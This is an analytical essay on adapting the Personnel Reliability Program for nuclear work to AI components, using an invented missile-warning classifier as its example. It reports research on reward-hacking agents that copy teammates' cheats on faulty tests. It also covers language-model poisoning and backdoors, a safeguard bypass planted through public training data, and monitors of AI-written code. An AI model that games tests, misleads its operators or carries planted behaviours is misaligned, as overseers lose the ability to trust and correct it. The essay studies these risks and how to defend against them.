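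Certification lasts at most 12 months. Each year a supervisor reviews the person's conduct, medical staff assess their health, managers evaluate them, and the department reviews their security file. They also take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. They must report their own problems and those of certified colleagues. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph, though this is no longer a general requirement, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*

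If officials have any doubt about a person, they must decide against that person. The Air Force, however, tells its commanders not to decertify people merely to avoid risk.

The program's rule for adding new kinds of posts would be especially useful for AI. Before managers add one, they must analyze its risks and consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make screening unnecessary. If so, they must use those controls where practicable.

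A rule that the Department of Energy (2026) published in May would make the Human Reliability Program regulation expire after five years unless the department extends it. The rule is due to take effect on July 13. The department gave most of the other regulations the rule covers only one year.

### What an insider could change

Someone working at an AI developer could alter a model's training data, its labels, the training code or the finished weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. These two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

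Sabotage is easier to detect than subversion because a damaged model usually scores worse on ordinary tests. A subverted model might behave normally except in rare conditions the insider chose. Banerjee and Aarne think tests of a model's outward behavior are unlikely to uncover even a basic hidden behavior of this kind. Examining the model's internal workings can often reveal more, but an attacker may design the change to escape that too. Millions of successful trials on ordinary images would therefore be weak evidence that no insider had tampered with the model.

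A very small amount of altered data can be enough to compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 altered documents compromised models of every size tested, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job.

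According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 250 altered documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016 percent of the largest training run. At the same average length, the whole run would contain about 155 million documents, and an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1 in 600 chance of seeing an altered one. If the 250 were in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 documents, reading 1,000 would give the auditor about a 92 percent chance. Checking data by hand is therefore much more promising in the last stage of training than in the first, provided the auditor would recognize an altered document.

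The experiments tested only a simple planted behavior, producing gibberish, in models much smaller than the best current ones. They do not show that so few documents could make a leading model carry out a complicated plan.

Auditors can also miss a hidden behavior if they test a supplier's data separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that altered data with little effect of its own can create a hidden behavior once clean data is added. In one experiment, the planted behavior was answering in German, which is harmless. A model trained only on the altered examples never did so. After the researchers added a large amount of similar clean data, it answered in German 72 percent of the time under the chosen condition and never under other conditions. None of the training examples contained any German, so searching them for German would not have revealed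 the behavior.

The effect also occurred in a small image classifier, which is closer to a missile-warning component than a language model is. The planted error appeared in about 10 percent of the relevant test images before the researchers added clean data and in about 60 percent afterwards. The language models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the altered ones. Still, a buyer who tested only the suspect data would have approved it in good faith. The buyer also needs to test the model trained on all the data together.

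### What developers and the Pentagon require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage risks from their internal use of models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state laws set no minimum standard for how developers manage these risks. It proposes that developers tell regulators how they check the backgrounds of people in high-risk roles, how many staff can use, retrain or copy a model, and how many staff they have flagged. Developers would report this confidentially because the information could help a malicious employee.

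The controls Anthropic has published for its more capable models include more than 100 security measures, and a second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. These measures focus on preventing theft. They may also make it harder to secretly replace a model's weights, but they offer less protection against an employee whose job is to write the training data.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats these safeguards are designed to stop. The company defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A program like the PRP would screen these people first. Anthropic says that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far. A newer version of its policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and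 including the chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic also makes a version of Claude for national security agencies. As of February, everyone who used it needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work on an approved network. Clearing the users does not show whether the engineers who trained the model are reliable.

The Pentagon could extend the PRP to a vendor's engineers through its contracts. The PRP manual already tells the services to write the program's requirements into contracts for nuclear operations. Under the Department of Defense instruction, contractors may fill nuclear posts only if the head of the service or agency decides that the work requires them and that their services are essential. The contract must name a military or civilian official to certify the contractors.

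Regular personal contact would be difficult if the official worked at a base in Nebraska and the engineer at a company office in San Francisco. The manual allows exceptions for people whom nobody can routinely observe, but each exception requires a written plan for that person and approval by a general or an official of similar rank. These exceptions seem meant for unusual cases, but most of a vendor's engineers would need one.

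### Code that no employee wrote

A program that vets only people would also overlook AI models, a major source of new software. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Employees can review what Claude writes, but Anthropic acknowledged in February that many do so carelessly. Almost everything they review is harmless, so they become less cautious, and most accept at least some changes automatically. For more than 90 percent of employees, a second model checked at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands. This model raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered and summarized the alerts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records.

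In a test, the checking model detected 91 percent of 187 staged attacks. That detection rate is better measured than the PRP's rate for people, though real attacks may be subtler. To find out who had changed a warning component, a commander would need records of what both the AI tools and the staff did.

### Citizenship and numbers

The PRP's citizenship rule and its limit on the number of posts are hard to apply to a commercial AI model, which depends on company staff, contractors, data workers and open-source developers, many of them foreign. The manual makes one exception for foreigners. NATO allies whose personnel have access to US nuclear weapons must run an equivalent program, but those personnel may not have access to US nuclear command and control systems. A foreign engineer who works on a model for those systems would therefore not qualify for this exception.

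Citizenship is also a crude test of loyalty. The Soviet spy John Walker was an American, and most foreign engineers at AI companies have presumably never considered spying for anyone. The citizenship rule is easier to defend as a way to limit a foreign government's influence, because that government may be able to threaten an employee's relatives.

The number of people to screen is a bigger obstacle. Screening every employee of a developer with 5,000 staff would make the PRP almost 50% larger than it was in 2016, without counting anyone outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives some idea of how much work outsiders do. One person reading a chat a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,100 years to read them all.

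Screening everyone a developer pays would not stop outsiders from tampering with its training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who did not work for the Chinese company DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne report that users could then get around the model's safeguards.

### Privacy, recruitment and false accusations

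Medical staff can share a service member's health information with the PRP without the member's permission. A contractor's employee has to authorize the release, and can refuse, but will not get the post without it. That requirement may be reasonable for someone who can alter a missile-warning model on their own, but it is much harder to justify for someone who labels a few thousand photographs that two other people will also label.

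Drug rules, such as the PRP's lifetime ban for using drugs that could cause flashbacks, could exclude many otherwise suitable engineers. The Energy Department's less strict rule bars people who have used a hallucinogen in the past five years or had a flashback from earlier use. Engineers with rare skills can also find well-paid work that involves no drug tests or psychological interviews. The federal biosecurity board worried about losing researchers in this way. If the military loses good engineers, its models may have more accidental faults, which are probably far more common than sabotage.

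Screening is also poor at predicting malicious insiders, who are rare, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Nor could an investigator identify a saboteur simply by counting mistakes in the work. An honest worker who mislabels 1 percent of 50,000 images makes 500 errors, twice the number of altered documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Suppose testers find a hidden flaw in a warning model, and 200 people worked on its data. Suspending all 200 would stop the project and damage many careers, even if only one of them planted the flaw. Suspicion might fall first on people with foreign relatives. Reinstatement can also be slow, as it was for the Energy Department's suspended transport agents.

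The PRP manual offers a fairer way to treat mistakes. It lists unauthorized changes to data or software as a reason to doubt someone's reliability, but counts it in the person's favor if the change was accidental or they promptly tried to correct it.

### Alternatives to screening everyone

The military could screen only the people who work on the final version of a model, require signed records of every change, or have another team rebuild and retest the model.

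| Approach | What it could prevent or reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screen those who work on the final version | Some unreliable people with direct access | Faults inherited from an earlier model or from outside data |
| Signed records of every change | Unrecorded changes, replaced files, the source of a known fault | A harmful change that an authorized person signs |
| Independent rebuilding and retesting | Changes missing from the records, some faults the first team overlooked | Faults in data that both teams use |

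**Screening a small group** fits the PRP's rule of keeping the number of people in the program small. It works best for a model the military trains from scratch, such as a small classifier of satellite images, because a few dozen cleared people might do all the work. It offers less protection if the military adapts a commercial language model, since the flaw may already be in the model. The work of Clarke and colleagues suggests that adding clean military data would not necessarily reduce the problem. But they mixed the clean and altered data in one training set, so the result may not apply to a model that someone else has already trained.

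**Signed records** apply equally to citizens, foreigners and software. A digital signature shows which person or system approved a file and reveals later changes. In the example of the 200 data workers, good records might show that only three had handled the images connected with the flaw, which would clear the other 197. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the copies of a model saved during training, recording the source of its data, and independently confirming that the model matches the approved copy before it enters service.

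Keeping a complete record of training can be impractical for a large model. Storing 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 200 gigabytes, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 training steps would take 20,000 terabytes. Saving a copy every 1,000 steps would take only 20 terabytes, but it would leave more opportunity for unrecorded changes. A classifier with 50 million parameters is 2,000 times smaller, so the military could save every step in about 10 terabytes.

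A second signature helps only if the second person understands the change. A reviewer can check a short piece of code by reading it but can't judge a new set of model weights that way, so they would have to run tests, ideally ones that whoever made the change had not seen.

In **rebuilding**, a separate team retrains the model from the recorded data and code. The rebuilt version should lack any unrecorded change made to the original. But training usually involves some randomness, so two runs can produce different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Banerjee and Aarne say that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering, and they call for research on exactly repeatable training. In the meantime, the teams can compare how the two models behave, although this may miss a difference that appears only in rare conditions.

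If both teams use the same poisoned data, both models may have the same flaw. A team that collects its own data gives better protection but costs more. For language models, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers and using the models to check one another. These models could also share flaws, because the developers may have trained on the same public web pages.

The military could combine these approaches by following the Energy Department's rule about trying other controls first. It would begin with signed records, restricted access and independent tests, then identify who could still make a harmful change without anyone else noticing. For a small classifier, that might leave a handful of people to screen. Those screened should include anyone who can edit the records or choose the tests, even if they have never trained a model.

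## What the cases imply for one AI warning component

Screened engineers can still build a faulty component, so the military also has to vet the component itself. The example here is a small classifier that examines infrared satellite images at a missile-warning center. It labels each heat source as a launch, a wildfire or reflected sunlight, and the label appears beside the image on an analyst's screen. The classifier cannot send a warning to anyone else or issue an order. The classifier, the rules for vetting it and the figures from its year in service are invented for illustration.

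Nobody seems to have published a plan for applying the PRP itself to AI. The nearest proposal is *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which compares AI systems with human insiders in general. Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual checks on a job applicant carries over directly to AI, but that several have rough analogies. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. A model's country of origin resembles an applicant's nationality. A public body could keep a record of models' past misconduct, like a criminal record. But the vendor writes the model card, so a buyer should check it as carefully as a CV.

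### The nine elements, one by one

In this scheme the warning center's commander is the certifying official. An independent test team acts like the PRP's medical authority. It decides which technical facts bear on the classifier's fitness and reports them to the commander, who decides what to do. The vendor supplies evidence but takes no part in these decisions.

| PRP element | Counterpart for the classifier | Evidence | Who decides | What triggers suspension |
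|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US citizenship | **None** | – | – | – |
| 2. Security clearance | Partial: a check on the model's origins | Signed records of data, code and weights; screening of the few people who could alter them unnoticed | Security office | A gap in the records, or theft of a copy |
| 3. Full qualification | Certification tests | Results on images the vendor has never seen | Test team | Failure in a repeat test |
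| 4. Verification of reliability before assignment | A certificate for one exact configuration | Test report and list of known weaknesses | Commander | A configuration that no longer matches |
| 5. Continuous evaluation | Monitoring in service | Logs, a detector of unfamiliar inputs, planted images, analysts' reports | Commander | Repeated rejections, a missed planted launch, or loss of confidence |
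| 6. Medical evaluation | Partial: a check of hardware and data links | Known images sent through the whole system every hour | Shift supervisor | A wrong answer on a known image |
| 7. Personnel file review | Partial: an incident history | Failures of earlier versions and related models | Commander | An old incident that the vendor concealed |
| 8. Personal interview | **None** | – | – | – |
| 9. Personal qualifying criteria | Proficiency, alertness and adaptability have counterparts; integrity, emotional stability, social adjustment, allegiance and attitude have **none** | Tests with noisy images and missing data | Test team | Accuracy below the certified level |

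The commander could interview the engineers instead of the classifier and ask which situations worry them most. Their answers might reveal a weakness the tests had missed, but the interview would assess the engineers. Similarly, a citizenship rule could apply to the people who built the model, which would make it part of the check on the model's origins.

Professional competence is the only one of the five traits in the Department of Defense definition of reliability that has a clear counterpart in this classifier. The others, such as integrity and loyalty, matter most when nobody is checking what a person does, and an image classifier has no comparable conduct to judge.

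### A year in service

In January, the test team runs the entry tests. The commander will accept at most one false launch report a month. The classifier checks one image a second, so that limit is one false report in about 2.6 million images. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the classifier meets the limit takes about 7.8 million images without a false report. The team draws them at random from a three-year archive so that they cover every season. The classifier makes no false reports and passes.

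The archive contains only 600 launches, nearly all of them space flights and missile tests. The classifier finds every one, which supports a miss rate below 0.5 percent for launches of those kinds. This result is not evidence that the classifier would detect an attack that uses decoys. The test team also damages 60 copies of the classifier, each in a different way, and the monitoring system detects the damage in 51. The commander signs the certificate, which lists the nine undetected faults as known weaknesses.

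In April, the vendor retrains the classifier to find faint launches. The certificate does not cover the new version, so the old one stays in use while the new one labels the same images in the background. Over two weeks and 1.2 million images, their labels differ 212 times. The new version is right in 180 of those cases, but 29 of the other 32 are gas flares at an oil field, which it labels as launches.

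This version would have passed under a rule based on overall accuracy, but the commander rejects it because 29 false launch reports in two weeks is far above the limit. The vendor's second attempt passes in May, when tested on images that neither earlier version had processed.

**August: unfamiliar inputs.** At 2 a.m. on August 9, the detector rejects four images in a row from one satellite. It does so twice more within the hour. The screens show the classifier as unavailable, and two extra analysts take over with an older rule-based program. The commander then suspends the classifier. Staff use an up-to-date list to find and stop all three copies, which are at the center, at its backup site and inside a program that compiles daily summaries.

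The test team finds that the satellite's operators switched to a spare cooling unit on August 6. The images have carried a faint stripe since then, which grew stronger as the unit warmed up. The team removes the stripe from the last three days of images, about 260,000 of them, and runs them through a copy of the classifier. Three labels change. One of those images shows a small research rocket, which the classifier had labeled a wildfire and an analyst had spotted on radar.

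Engineers add software that removes the stripe. This changes the certified configuration, so the test team checks the whole system again, including on launches with a stripe added. On August 18, after a nine-day suspension, the commander returns the classifier to duty. A reviewing official later examines the suspension and requires satellite operators to tell the center before they change equipment.

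By December the detector has taken the classifier out of service four times. Three of those removals were without good cause, which is within the commander's limit of one false removal a month. The August removal was justified, but it came three days after the images changed, and the classifier mislabeled a real launch during those three days.

### Where the comparison with a person fails

The August investigation would have been impossible with Lieutenant Reyes, because nobody could make her relive three days with one detail changed to see whether she would decide differently. Engineers can copy the classifier, reset it, run it on millions of images and examine its internal calculations. The test team can therefore often find the cause of a mistake by experiment, while a commander has to infer it from interviews and records.

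A classifier also has no biography, career or fear of punishment, and much of the PRP depends on these. An officer's past helps the commander predict how she will behave, and the prospect of losing her job gives her a reason to behave well. Martin and Mercer suggest that deterrence could still work on outsiders who might tamper with an AI system, but not on the system itself. But the classifier has no debts for a foreign intelligence service to exploit and no reason to conceal a fault from its commander.

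A vendor can also replace every parameter of the classifier overnight, whereas people rarely change that much so quickly. The certificate therefore applies to a configuration instead of a name.

An adversary with a stolen copy of the classifier can practice attacks on it. Suppose one random heat pattern in ten million makes the classifier miss a launch. An adversary who tests 1,000 patterns a second on the copy would find one that works in less than three hours on average, and nobody at the warning center would know. An intelligence service that wants to recruit Reyes has no duplicate of her to practice on, and she may report its first approach if it fails. The classifier should therefore be suspended if a copy is stolen, even if it still works perfectly.

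All copies of the component share the same flaws, so the commander has to get an independent check from a different model, a different sensor or a person.

### What the two-person rule requires

The two-person rule covers honest mistakes as well as unauthorized acts, according to a 2013 US Air Force instruction. The current version is in *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). An older Air Force text barred anyone with interim certification from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, presumably because nobody else would be on board to stop them.

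The rule gives little protection if both checkers fail for the same reason. Suppose each mistakes 1 percent of a difficult kind of image, such as sunlight on high clouds, for a launch. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one in 10,000 of these images (0.01 × 0.01).

If the errors are correlated, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between the errors:

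chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] × √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated. With equal error rates, a correlation of 1 means that the checkers always fail together. When both error rates are 1 percent, the formula reduces to 0.0001 + 0.0099*ρ*:

| Correlation between errors | Images that fool both checkers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
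| 0 (independent) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.26 | 27 |
| 0.36 | 37 |
| 1 (two copies of one model) | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the pair 11 times worse than it would be if the two were independent. The values 0.26 and 0.36 are average correlations from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested pairs of open language models on true and false statements by reading the models' internal activity. The higher value is for two models from the same family, and the lower is for models from different families.

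In their tests, mixing families reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Those models made many mistakes, so they would often have been wrong together by coincidence. If each checker were wrong on 1 percent of images, coincidence would account for only one shared error per 10,000 images, and correlation for nearly all the rest. Mixing families would then help more, reducing shared errors from 37 to 27 per 10,000 images, provided that the correlations were the same for such accurate checkers.

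A rule that requires two parties to agree also has a drawback in missile warning, where doing nothing can be a failure. Around a weapon, doing nothing is usually safe, so it makes sense that either person can stop the work. If each checker independently misses 1 percent of real launches, and an alert requires both to report one, the warning center will miss 199 launches in 10,000, instead of 100 with a single checker. A disagreement between the two should therefore go to an analyst and never count as "no launch".

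### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their developers and designs differed.

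The overlap can be even larger in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time but was often outvoted.

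Researchers sometimes express this overlap as a number of effective votes. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective votes = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. The combinations had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and the best single model matched or beat the panel. But the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, so combining models can still be worthwhile.

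Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, although the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Still, a test team would do better to count the images on which every checker fails than to estimate that number from pairwise correlations.

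The evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures in programs written by stronger models overlapped less with other models' failures. The type of task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. A classifier with three labels is more like a multiple-choice test.

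Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another, as colleagues do. These results suggest that such checks help less than one would expect from the number of vendors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the independence of each pair of models, and again whenever either model changes. In the invented year, the April update would have required a new measurement. Measuring independence can be hard without labeled examples, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating how much models' failures overlap from their answers to unrelated questions. That method would not work on a classifier that only labels images.

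Two systems can also share a mistake that comes from a definition they both use rather than from their code. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes satellite catalogue software that calculated each figure in two separate ways and compared the results. Both calculations relied on the same misreading of a definition, so they agreed on a wrong number. Similarly, if two teams building missile warning classifiers define a launch as a heat source that climbs for at least 60 seconds, both classifiers will miss a missile whose engine burns out sooner.

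Nearly all of these measurements come from language models, and the figures for image classifiers may differ. For the warning center, a different kind of sensor is probably a better second checker than a different model. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in any classifier that uses infrared images, but it does not produce a false radar track. Radar confirmation takes longer, however, because ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

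### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Two AI systems that start out independent may not stay independent if they can read each other's work. The image classifier cannot read another system's work, but language-model agents might write and review its updates.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents got programming problems that each included a faulty test, which only code that broke the rules could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

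Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but the record also showed them code that passed the test, which would explain why many copied even the rejected cheats.

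Warnings from honest agents were more effective, especially early on. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Once the record included an accepted cheat, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the 94 percent figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary work. But it shows that a model's record when it works alone can be a poor guide to its behavior in a team.

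People can corrupt one another too, as the airmen who shared LSD at F.E. Warren did. But engineers can counter this by starting each task with a new agent, which a squadron commander can't do. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat 70 percent of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

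A new agent should therefore review the classifier's updates, with access to the code and the rules but not to the record of what earlier reviewers accepted. If two agents review the same change, each should submit its judgment before seeing the other's.

### An analyst who defers to the classifier

An analyst is less likely than a second model to share the classifier's flaws, because the analyst and the classifier learned in different ways. The analyst may also know things that the satellite images do not show, such as that an exercise is under way. The main danger is that the analyst will stop checking. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports that this happens in aviation, medicine and nuclear work, even with highly accurate systems. Experts verify less, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the automation fails.

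Suppose the analyst copies the classifier's label in a share *g* of cases. In the rest, the analyst judges the image independently and has the same error rate as the classifier, *p*. The chance that both are wrong is then:

*p* × [*g* + (1 − *g*) × *p*]

If *p* is 1 percent and *g* is 26 percent, both are wrong on 27 difficult images in 10,000. Two models with an error correlation of 0.26 are both wrong equally often, and the two formulas match whenever the correlation equals *g*. An analyst who defers a quarter of the time is therefore no better as a second checker than a second model whose errors are moderately correlated with the first's.

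Improving the classifier may not help much if analysts trust it more as a result. Suppose engineers reduce its error rate on these images from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Analysts notice and start copying 90 percent of its labels instead of 10 percent. The number of images that both the classifier and the analyst mislabel then falls only from about 11 in 10,000 to 9.

No public figure seems to exist for how often missile-warning crews defer to their equipment. The test team could measure it in drills by showing analysts wrong labels. If analysts accept 50 of 200 wrong labels, the rate is about 25 percent. Shanahan expects over-trust to be worst in a crisis, so a rate measured in calm conditions would probably be too low. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

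Hiding the classifier's label until the analyst has entered a judgment can reduce deference. This is practical for the few images the classifier labels as launches. It adds some seconds, which matters when a decision may have to follow within minutes, but it gives the commander two opinions that are closer to independent.

Analyst review does much less for missed launches. The classifier dismisses nearly all of the 86,400 images that arrive each day, too many for analysts to check. If they checked a random one in 1,000, they would review about 86 a day, and an image of a missed launch would have a 0.1 percent chance of being among them. Even a careful analyst would rarely see such an image, so the center needs radar or another satellite to detect launches the classifier misses.

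### Certifying the classifier as equipment

This may seem too elaborate for software. Lin points out that machine learning is still a way of programming computers, and the Defense Department already has a program for nuclear hardware, set out in its *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The parts of the table that work best for the classifier are tests, a fixed configuration, monitoring and withdrawal after a fault, all of which engineers use for ordinary equipment. The parts that make the PRP distinctive, such as the interview and the judgment of character, have no counterpart in the classifier.

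The PRP's record is also a weak reason to copy it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many dangerous people it catches, and Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them. Engineers can measure how well the classifier's monitoring works, so they don't need to borrow methods from a field that can't measure how well its own methods work. Borrowing the PRP's vocabulary could also do harm, because an analyst who hears that the classifier has passed a "personnel reliability" program may trust it more and check it less.

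The Federation of American Scientists memo takes the equipment approach. It proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear systems, with performance tests in realistic conditions, trials with human operators and simulated attacks. It does not mention the PRP. With operator trials, equipment certification can cover how people defer to the software as well as the software itself.

A supporter of the PRP could accept all of this and reply that the program's most useful feature is that a commander who loses confidence in someone can act before anyone has proved a fault. That power has little to do with character, and it allows for surprises that equipment tests miss. Tests cover conditions that someone thought to list, and nobody can list every image a satellite will produce. In the invented year, no test plan mentioned a spare cooling unit. A certifying official with a commander's power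 could have held back the flattering version of GPT-4o because of the testers' unease.

The reply is a good argument for adding that power to an equipment certificate, but not for putting the classifier through a personnel program. The equipment approach is the better starting point for this component. The commander would certify the classifier on its test results, monitor it, and could suspend it on suspicion as long as the older program and the extra analysts could take over.

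A language-model agent that can send messages, edit files and choose how to carry out a task can also mislead its operators or work around an instruction, so testers can examine its conduct as well as its accuracy. Its certificate would then need to cover some of the criteria that have no counterpart in the image classifier, especially candor.
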